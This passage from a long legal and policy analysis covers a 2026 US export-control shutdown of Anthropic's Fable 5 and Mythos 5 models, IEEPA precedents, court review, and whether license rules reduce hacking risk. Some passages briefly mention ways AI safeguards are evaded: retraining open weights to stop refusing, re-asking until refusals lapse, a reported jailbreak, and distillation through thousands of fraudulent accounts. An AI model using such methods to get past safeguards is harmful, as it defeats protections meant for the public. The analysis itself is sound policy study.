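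Nichols reasoned that a rule indirectly regulates something only if that thing is one of the rule's targets. Officials who closed the New York Times for smuggling drugs along with its newspapers might not be regulating news, but they would be if they cut off its ink and paper to keep Russian propaganda out of the country. In its own documents, the government named users' data and Chinese propaganda as its targets, and described the data as text, images, video and audio.

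He took this approach from a 1991 appeals court decision about a businessman who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The businessman lost because the travel ban was meant to keep dollars from Cuba, and its connection to the posters was too remote.

Nichols also held that the ban probably violated the exception for personal communications. The government had argued that messages on TikTok transfer something of value because the company profits from them. Nichols answered that telephone companies profit from calls too, and that Congress must have meant value passing between the people communicating.

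In September 2020, in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked a similar ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, relying on the First Amendment rather than IEEPA's exceptions. She found that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, and that the government had plenty of evidence about China but little about the app. She pointed to narrower options, such as keeping WeChat off government devices. She refused the Justice Department's request to suspend the order during its appeal, even after it gave her more evidence about its security concerns, according to *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* on Eric Goldman's blog.

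These were all preliminary rulings by trial judges, and no appeals court decided whether they were right, because President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021. In the Pennsylvania case, the government had warned that the judge's reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", a phrase Jeydel and Egan (2021) used as the title of their commentary. Congress later passed a separate law, which the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland*.

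### Code that nobody owns

Treasury lost a different kind of software case in 2024, over its sanctions on Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of cryptocurrency payments. Users deposit coins in a common pool and withdraw them to a new address, which makes the payment hard to trace. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, including the addresses of the program's code, which barred Americans from using it.

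Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash's code, because a 2020 procedure involving more than 1,100 people had permanently removed the developers' ability to change or delete its central parts. Six users sued, including a man who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) explained for the Fifth Circuit that IEEPA lets the government block only property, meaning something a person can own. Ownership normally includes being able to keep others from using a thing. No one could do that with the Tornado Cash code at issue, so it was not property. The court added that the code was not a contract or a service either, even under Treasury's broad definition. Willett called the government's concerns about laundering legitimate and suggested that Congress could update the statute. Treasury removed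 Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

The decision does little to help Anthropic, because the company owns Fable 5, decides who may use it, can change it, and switched it off in an evening. Willett also said people can own rights in services and contracts, which supports treating a subscription as property.

The decision matters more for open-weight models, since a developer that has released the weights can no longer control who runs them. The comparison is still imperfect, because each downloaded copy sits on a computer that someone owns, whereas there was only one set of Tornado Cash code. The Berman Amendment would probably protect open weights better, because anyone can download the same file and the amendment applies regardless of format.

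### Sanctions that already cover cloud services

Treasury has used IEEPA to restrict access to hosted software. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable letter notes that Treasury's Russia sanctions extend to certain "cloud-based services". The rule, in force since September 2024, bars Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with cloud services for business software used to manage a company or to design and manufacture products. An American provider breaks the rule if it lets an engineer in Russia use its design program through a browser, even though she never receives a copy.

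This is the closest thing to a working ban on foreign use of a hosted model, and it is much narrower than the June directive. It covers one country and two categories of software, and companies had three months to comply. It also mostly doesn't restrict the exchange of information, since a program for running a factory is a tool, while a chatbot's replies are harder to separate from information.

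Executive Order 13873 looks more promising at first. Trump used it in 2019 to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology, including for hacking, which is close to what officials said they feared from Fable 5. The order lets Commerce block deals in technology that adversaries supply, and Commerce used it in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

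But the order mainly protects Americans from foreign technology. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a poor fit for restricting an American model's foreign users, because it targets imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are adversaries. Officials could hardly call Canada an adversary.

### A ban on foreign use of a hosted model

Suppose a president declared an emergency over foreign hacking and prohibited American companies from providing Fable 5 to any foreign national. The order would cover hosted access without stretching any definition, since providing access is a service. A court would have to decide whether the order regulates information.

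A model's replies appear to count as information protected by IEEPA, because they are mostly text, the statute's list of protected materials is only a set of examples, and the medium does not matter. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the directive, argues that it exceeds both IEEPA and ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

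The government's best answer is that a model's reply does not yet exist when the customer asks for it. Treasury's Iran sanctions rules exclude from the Berman Amendment's protection any material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, along with services that help to create it. In 2011 the Third Circuit accepted this rule in the case of Ali Amirnazmi, an engineer convicted over dealings with Iranian companies that involved software for the chemical industry. As Beetlestone summarized the decision, the government may restrict material made to suit one buyer but not mass-produced material. A model's reply is highly customized, since the model writes it in response to one customer's request.

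That answer has become weaker since 2011, when the Third Circuit upheld Treasury's rule as a permissible reading of the statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves rather than defer to the agency. Nichols had already concluded that the rule went too far, because restricting a service can be a way of controlling information. The Third Circuit's decision still binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in Washington, D.C.

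Beetlestone also thought the reason for the distinction mattered more than whether a video already existed. Amirnazmi's sales had little to do with the free exchange of ideas, while TikTok's users exchanged videos with hundreds of millions of people. A ban on Fable 5 falls somewhere between the two cases, because each reply goes to one customer but the service has an enormous number of users.

The two judges' tests would probably give different results. Under Beetlestone's test, the order would be vulnerable if the replies count as protected information, because it would stop all of them, including the payroll advice. Under Nichols's test, much would depend on how officials explained the order. It would target information if it were meant to stop foreigners from reading hacking instructions, but an activity if it were meant to stop them from having the model break into computers. In the second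 case, the lost payroll advice would be a side effect. Fable 5 can do both, so officials who wanted the order to survive would have reason to emphasize the second purpose in their memos.

Customers would have a weaker argument under the exception for personal communications. TikTok carries messages between its users, but a chatbot's customer exchanges messages with the company's own product. Even if that counts as a personal communication, a subscriber pays the other party to it, which is the transfer of value that Nichols had in mind. A free user would have a better argument than a subscriber.

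The Berman Amendment protects imports and exports of information, so an accountant in Lyon could rely on it to receive a model's replies. Oddly, a foreigner in the United States would have to rely on the First Amendment instead, because a reply sent from Virginia to, say, a Brazilian student in Boston is not an import or export in the ordinary sense.

| | IEEPA | ECRA and the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The president declares an emergency over a mainly foreign threat | BIS lists the item or applies an end-use control |
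| Hosted use from abroad | Covered as a service | Probably not an export under current rules |
| Foreign engineer opens the weights | Unclear, since she has no property interest in them | Probably a deemed export |
| Replies | The Berman Amendment may protect them | Controlled only if they contain unpublished technology |
| Order to a single company | No direct equivalent of an is-informed letter | Is-informed letter, effective at once |
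| Court review | Ordinary review of agency action | Constitutional claims, but not ordinary review |

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June directive than the export rules were. That is probably right for a ban on every foreign national, because the Berman Amendment would give Anthropic a defense that the military-intelligence rule does not. Ordinary court review would also hurt the government's case. Nichols also faulted Commerce for failing to consider an obvious alternative, since its ban would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold TikTok. A judge could similarly ask why an order aimed at Russian and Chinese spies had to include Canada.

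IEEPA is the stronger tool against particular users. Russia's GRU has been on Treasury's sanctions list since 2016, so selling it a subscription to Fable 5 was already illegal before June 12. Treasury can fine a company that did not know who its customer was, which gives providers a reason to check. The sanctions make it illegal to serve a GRU officer who opens an account under a French name, without cutting off anyone else in France, but they do not stop him from opening the account.

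## Can a court review such an order?

A company that thinks an export order is illegal will struggle to get a judge to rule on it. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that conflicts with a statute, skips a required procedure or lacks a reasonable explanation. ECRA exempts almost everything the Commerce Department does under it from these lawsuits (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

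A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the order violates the Constitution, or that the agency plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it (an ultra vires claim).

### What a challenger has to show

The older authority is *United States v. Bozarov*, a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision about ECRA's predecessor, which had a similar exemption. A trial judge had dismissed an indictment for unlicensed exports, reasoning that Congress could not give an agency so much power and also bar judicial review. The Ninth Circuit upheld the statute, noting that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

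The leading modern case, the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), shows how limited court review can be. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 Commerce put it on the Entity List for using forced labor, which the company denied. The company argued that ECRA allows Commerce to list foreigners only for threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programs. The statute also mentions human rights, but in a different paragraph.

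Judge Gregory Katsas did not ask whether this was the best reading of ECRA, because he held that the company had to show that Commerce had violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. The company could not show this, since another clause lets Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. Katsas also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. He quoted an earlier judge's description of an ultra vires claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

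Other parts of Katsas's opinion would hurt a company fighting a letter like Anthropic's even more. He doubted that a court could hear an ultra vires claim that an agency broke its own rules. Many of the best arguments against the June directive rely on BIS's own regulations, which define "export" as a closed list and limit the military-intelligence rule to a few countries. An agency must follow its regulations, but an exporter may have no way to enforce them.

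Katsas also refused to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence against the mill, because Congress had barred that kind of review. He gave no weight to a pending bill that would have required Commerce to list human rights abusers, so citing the Remote Access Security Act probably wouldn't help a challenger either.

| Objection to the June 2026 directive | Could a court in Washington hear it? |
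|---|---|
| BIS's rules don't treat remote use as an export | Doubtful, because it rests on a regulation |
| The military-intelligence rule covers only a few countries | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Lutnick gave no facts to support the risk he named | Not as an ultra vires claim |
| Section 4817 allows interim controls only on technology that officials have already identified | Yes, but Commerce could fall back on the military-intelligence rule |
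| The order punished Anthropic for its views | Yes, as a constitutional claim |
| Anthropic had no fair chance to respond | Yes, as a constitutional claim |

The section 4817 argument comes closest to meeting the standard Katsas set, because Congress wrote that limit into the statute. But Commerce needs only one valid basis for a letter, and the clause that defeated Changji Esquel might again provide it.

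A company could also disobey the order and raise its objections when prosecutors charge it, which is how the Bozarov case reached the courts. Judges interpret criminal statutes for themselves, so the company might get a better hearing this way, but its executives would risk prison if the court rejected its objections.

### Do recent Supreme Court rulings help?

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), requiring judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling might seem to weaken *Changji Esquel*, which Commerce won partly because the court deferred to it.

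*Loper Bright* probably changes less than it seems to. The Court based that decision on the APA, and ECRA exempts Commerce from the APA's review provisions. Katsas had also explained that the ultra vires test was harder for challengers to overcome than *Chevron* deference, so ending that deference doesn't end the test. In 2025, in a case about storing nuclear waste in Texas, the Supreme Court repeated the Hail Mary comparison and confirmed that such claims rarely succeed. *Loper Bright* would still help a company persuade a judge that its reading of "export" is the better one, but it wouldn't show that Commerce's reading is plainly forbidden.

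The same obstacle limits the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of vast importance. In an ordinary case, the government has to show that permission, but in an ultra vires case, the challenger has to show a clear prohibition. A statute that doesn't mention hosted AI models contains neither, so the doctrine could defeat an order in an ordinary case but not in an ultra vires one. Katsas wrote that rules of interpretation can settle close cases but could not supply the clear prohibition that Changji Esquel needed.

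The major questions doctrine also may not apply to national security at all. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it in that area. Chief Justice Roberts relied on it in the 2026 tariff ruling, which involved a declared emergency, but that part of his opinion did not have a majority. Congress also gave Commerce broad power over exports, so the government could argue that Congress has already authorized such orders. A company would have a better argument against a license requirement for every frontier model than against an order covering two products from one company.

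A challenger also can't get around the problem by calling a statutory argument a constitutional one. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that alleging the president exceeded his authority under a statute doesn't automatically raise a constitutional claim.

### Legion's lawsuit

Only one known lawsuit challenged the June directive, and Anthropic was not a party to it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers, sued on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion's developers included Canadians who worked from Canada. Asked about the suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership. A company that needs Commerce to lift an order has an obvious reason not to sue.

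A plaintiff needs standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can fix. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it was building into its products. Legion's case was stronger because it had Canadian developers. If all of its staff had been US citizens working in the United States, the government could have answered that the letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving them and that Anthropic had chosen to end access for everyone.

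The government could still have used Legion's main legal argument against Legion. It could have argued that if using a hosted model is not an export, the letter never required Anthropic to cut off the Canadians, so Anthropic's caution caused the harm. Legion anticipated this in its complaint. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion said that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement. This is a good answer because few companies would have tested the letter's limits.

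Legion claimed that the directive exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA. It also argued that no existing classification covered access to models in the cloud, and that every frontier model could review code for flaws in the way that had worried officials. It asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to suspend it during the case.

Legion's claims varied in strength. ECRA's exemption stood in the way of the APA claim, and the point about other models was a factual argument that Katsas would not have considered. The IEEPA claim had some basis even though Lutnick did not invoke IEEPA, because Congress wrote IEEPA's protection for informational materials into section 4817, which he did invoke. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Legion's complaint raised that protection. This gave Legion a specific prohibition to point to, though Commerce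 could have replied that the military-intelligence rule contains no such exception.

No judge considered any of this. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. The case left open whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", which is how Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, described the issue in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

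### Why these cases end early

Officials likewise changed or withdrew the rules on encryption and gun files, and the 2020 TikTok and WeChat orders, before a court reached a final decision. They weren't always trying to avoid losing in court. President Biden had inherited the TikTok order, and Commerce lifted the June directive after negotiating with Anthropic, not with Legion.

In principle, a defendant can't end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct it was sued over. It has to show that it is "absolutely clear" the conduct won't happen again. In 2024 the Supreme Court applied this rule in the case of a man the FBI had taken off the No Fly List. The government had promised not to put him back based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously held that this promise was not enough to end his case.

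Legion could have relied heavily on that decision, because Lutnick's June 30 letter allowed Commerce to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed, which is a weaker promise than the FBI's. Courts also sometimes hear disputes that are already over if they are likely to recur and end too quickly to be fully litigated, and this shutdown lasted only 18 days.

But once its service is back, a company has little reason to keep paying lawyers. A claim for money would normally let a lawsuit continue, but people generally can't sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has allowed it, and the APA allows suits only for relief other than money damages. Legion would have been spending money to win a ruling that mostly benefited other companies.

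As a result, Commerce could send the same letter to another AI company, whose lawyers would have no ruling on whether the first one was legal. The lack of a ruling matters less to Commerce, because a company will usually comply before it disputes the letter.

The early endings probably also skew the existing law. Commerce had many reasons to settle with an American company whose products American businesses depended on, but no pressing reason to settle with a textile mill that it accused of using forced labor. It defended the mill's listing and won a strong precedent, which judges will have to work from in the next AI case.

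### A security claim with a thin record

Anthropic did sue over its earlier dispute with the Defense Department about limits on military use of Claude. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. A few days later, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems.

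In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended these measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

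Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she checked whether officials had acted as if they believed their claim that Anthropic was a saboteur. Several of their actions did not fit that claim. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed the company that they were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

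The judge ruled for Anthropic on several grounds. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, so it did not matter whether a model's output is speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them.

Under the APA, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had not given milder measures the serious consideration Congress required. She also found that the department had broken its own regulations, which required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. The official who wrote the memo had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

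Lin left the department free to buy its AI from another company. She refused to delay her order for a week, noting that the government had been under the earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

### The other half of the case

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second procurement law, and challenges to that exclusion go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

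The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Katsas, who wrote *Changji Esquel*, also wrote this opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Department of War had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority also found no constitutional violation.

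Two courts reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same dispute within a month. They were applying different statutes, but that explains only part of the difference. Lin treated the weakness of the evidence as a sign that officials had another motive, while the majority in Washington considered it Hegseth's job to judge the risks of a new technology.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Kevin Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive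 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after Lin's ruling that the government was expected to appeal it. The government's earlier appeal, against her March injunction, was already on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the Washington judges ruled.

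### How an export order would differ

Anthropic could not use much of what it won in California against Commerce, because Judge Lin's findings on the legal definition, the skipped procedures, the broken regulations and the pretext all came under the APA. Anthropic also lost its ultra vires claim against the president's order. Against an export order, it would mostly be left with retaliation and due process claims.

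The retaliation claim would be harder to prove. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics in the posts that announced the ban, but Lutnick's June letter contained no such language. Lin distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case in which judges upheld a presidential order on security grounds despite hostile remarks in a separate sheet of talking points. Lutnick's letter looks more like that order, and Hegseth's approving comments would be the equivalent of the talking points. Commerce could add that Amazon had reported a real jailbreak, and that OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

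Anthropic could still argue that the order was retaliation for its speech. If a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for an order, the government must prove that it would have issued the order without that motive, not just that it could have. If other public models had the same abilities, Commerce would need to explain why it sent a letter only to Anthropic. Courts also often let plaintiffs with constitutional claims seek evidence beyond the agency's file, such as emails between officials. The chance to get that evidence may be the most valuable part of a lawsuit for a company facing an unexplained order.

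Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no facts to answer, so Anthropic could argue that it was denied due process, citing the D.C. Circuit's August 2026 ruling for Hesai, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon had labeled a military company. The court held that the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, because officials had not shown a particular need for speed.

But Commerce had a better claim to urgency than the Pentagon did, because a jailbreak of a model that anyone can use is more pressing than a contract dispute. Officials had also spent hours on the phone with Anthropic before sending the letter. Anthropic would also have to show that it lost something the Constitution protects. Hesai lost the right to compete for government contracts. Commerce would cite a 1904 Supreme Court decision that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic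 could reply that it lost its American customers too, though the letter didn't formally require it to cut them off.

A company that wins in court might still not get its model back online. In Hesai's case, the court found only a procedural error, so it sent the matter back to the Pentagon and left the label in place. If a judge did the same with an export order, the company would get a hearing, but its model would stay offline in the meantime.

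Even a company with a strong case would have trouble getting a ruling in time. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court. If Anthropic had sued over the June directive on the next business day and the judge had ruled as quickly, Anthropic would have had its ruling on July 2, the day after Fable 5 came back.

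## Would a license requirement reduce the danger?

How much a license requirement reduces the danger depends mainly on where the model's weights are. A provider can shut off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once others have downloaded the weights, nobody can disable their copies. Legality is a separate question, since a lawful requirement may achieve nothing and even an unlawful one could keep a dangerous tool from a hostile army for a few months.

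### Cutting off hosted access

The total shutdown in June kept every foreign spy off both models, along with everybody else. A ban that covers only foreigners leaks.

A foreign user can get around a license requirement by using a virtual private network to appear to be in the United States, paying with a stolen card, or buying access from a reseller. An American user can also email a model's replies abroad. How much this matters depends on what the foreign user wants. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, may fit on a page, so one account or one helpful friend is enough. Distillation takes millions of exchanges, which a provider has a better chance of noticing.

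But even distillers have evaded access restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although the company did not offer Claude in China. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary.

A nationality rule would therefore mostly exclude people who obey it. The accountant in Lyon would lose her account the same day. A GRU officer, already barred by sanctions, would need a more convincing false identity. Passport checks would make evasion harder and would probably deter some ordinary criminals, who have less time and money than an intelligence service, but they would not stop American criminals.

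### Weights that the developer keeps

Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have a far worse record than controls on physical goods. Closed weights may be a partial exception, because they are kept in a few guarded data centers and a company that let a copy out would be giving away its product.

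A license requirement adds little protection against theft, because the company already wants to keep its model weights secure and a thief doesn't apply for a license. The requirement is most useful when a developer places a copy with a foreign cloud partner, because BIS can insist on security measures that the partner might not otherwise pay for. ECCN 4E091 would have worked roughly this way for companies in friendly countries.

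Guarding the weights also becomes less useful as the model's lead shrinks. Once a foreign developer has published an equally good model, a hostile government gains very little by stealing the American one.

### Weights that anyone can download

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish a model's weights give up its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

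Trade officials use the term "foreign availability" when a buyer can get a comparable item from a source the control does not reach. Under BIS's rules, the foreign item must be similar in quality, people must actually be able to obtain it, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. A model that anyone can download for free easily meets the last two conditions, so only quality is in question. Researchers usually measure this as a lag, which is how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one.

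*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models across two years on an index of overall ability. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends a good deal on the date it was measured.

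Open models have generally been further behind in hacking. In October, the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| What researchers measured | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
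| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Overall ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Simulated attacks on better-protected networks | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months when Moonshot published the weights |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. This is the most direct evidence of how long a restricted model kept its lead.

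A model can also do well on general tests but be poor at hacking. Kimi K3, an earlier version, trailed the closed models by about three months overall when Moonshot released its weights. But it failed all 41 times that testers at NIST, a Commerce Department agency, asked it to write the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models in the comparison succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average. Judging by the overall lag alone would have greatly overstated foreign availability.

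### Where a control could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The most obvious place to look for a chokepoint is before publication, since there is nothing left to license afterward.

BIS could amend its rules so that posting a powerful model counts as an export, as it did with encryption. An American developer would then need a license before posting one. Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would defeat the purpose of open access. It also argues that the rule would do little to prevent misuse within the United States.

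A license requirement would also do little at present to reduce the danger from foreign users. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 in Raschka's comparison, about six months behind the closed models and well below the Chinese model Kimi. If BIS had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on December 1, a hostile foreign user could have downloaded Kimi instead. According to Just Security, universities, startups and governments that can't afford their own frontier models would also build on Chinese ones.

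A second possibility is to restrict the chips that foreign developers need, as the November 2026 rule does. This is the only kind of control that could slow down Moonshot itself. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the chip controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. The recent trend is less clear, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Nobody knows how small the gap would be if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

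Controls might also have an effect when a foreign laboratory copies a hosted model by distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a laboratory that trains its model on Claude's answers gets few examples of advanced hacking. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard tests but badly at exploits. This explanation fits the longer lag in hacking, though Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, may have trained less for it. If this explanation is right, safeguards that apply to every user slowed the spread of hacking skills without Anthropic needing to know anyone's nationality.

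BIS can also put a company that distills another company's model on the Entity List. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Listing them could cut them off from American suppliers, but it can't take back a model they have already posted.

### What a delay is worth

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days later. Until then, Mythos 5 had scored higher on the AISI tests than any model a foreign intelligence service could download. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has a higher overall score than Fable 5.

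The 18-day shutdown covered about an eighth of that period. It could delay an attacker who wanted Fable 5 by 18 days at most, and by less if he had a good substitute, which he may well have had. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's results for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview, the version released in April, finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout the ban, and although its safeguards would have hindered the attacker, Fable 5's would have too.

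AISI values the lag because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to find and repair flaws before everyone else can download something as good. The shutdown took some of that time away from defenders too, and it did not delay the arrival of a comparable downloadable model unless it set back a laboratory that was distilling Fable 5 at the time.

A standing ban on these two models would not have achieved much more, since foreign users could have moved to the next American product. A ban on every American model of similar ability would do more, because hostile users who could not evade it would have to rely on downloadable models, leaving them permanently three to seven months behind.

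A few months can matter a great deal. No model had finished the 32-step attack before April 2026, and AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest jumps it has seen. An attacker who was six months behind in May had neither model. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, before any model had finished the 32-step attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore too early in arguing that June that such capabilities could no longer be reserved for well-meaning users.

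But the lag created by a ban helps only if software companies use the extra time to ship repairs faster. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, even though it was several months behind the frontier, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What defenders and customers lost

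Moussouris and other security experts argued that the ban hurt defenders, but the harm is hard to measure. Anthropic says the partners in Project Glasswing have found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI cautions that the recent surge in reported flaws may partly reflect greater interest in looking for them. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because Mythos 5 was offline for two or three weeks.

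The number may be small. Anthropic's older models remained available, presumably including Mythos Preview for the organizations that already had it, and Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on cybersecurity tests. Critics of the ban tended to argue both that foreigners could get similar abilities elsewhere and that defenders suffered badly without Fable 5. Each claim weakens the other, because defenders could use the substitutes too. The substitutes probably made the ban both less harmful than its critics feared and less useful than its supporters hoped.

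Disruption is a better argument against a license requirement. A hospital that has built Fable 5 into its security checks has to test a replacement and get it approved, while a criminal only has to open another account. Mayer Brown warned that any company selling AI tools that find software flaws could face the same treatment if BIS extended the letter's reasoning. That risk gives buyers a reason to hesitate.

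So far, the evidence that customers left American models is mostly advertising. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model a day later. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defense contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who collected these examples, write that none of this was a coincidence. The slogans were certainly a response to the ban, but the models came out too soon after it to have been trained in response.

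The same article also reports measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of that traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of the traffic among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so it is weak evidence of the ban's effect. It is also weak evidence of what large companies do, because OpenRouter's customers shop around. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which the article also mentions, had already chosen Alibaba's Qwen for national projects in 2025.

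The ban may still have changed some buyers' plans. Large organizations sign contracts for a year or more, so if a government decided in June to depend less on American AI, the change might not appear in usage data until 2027.

### An earlier control on hacking tools

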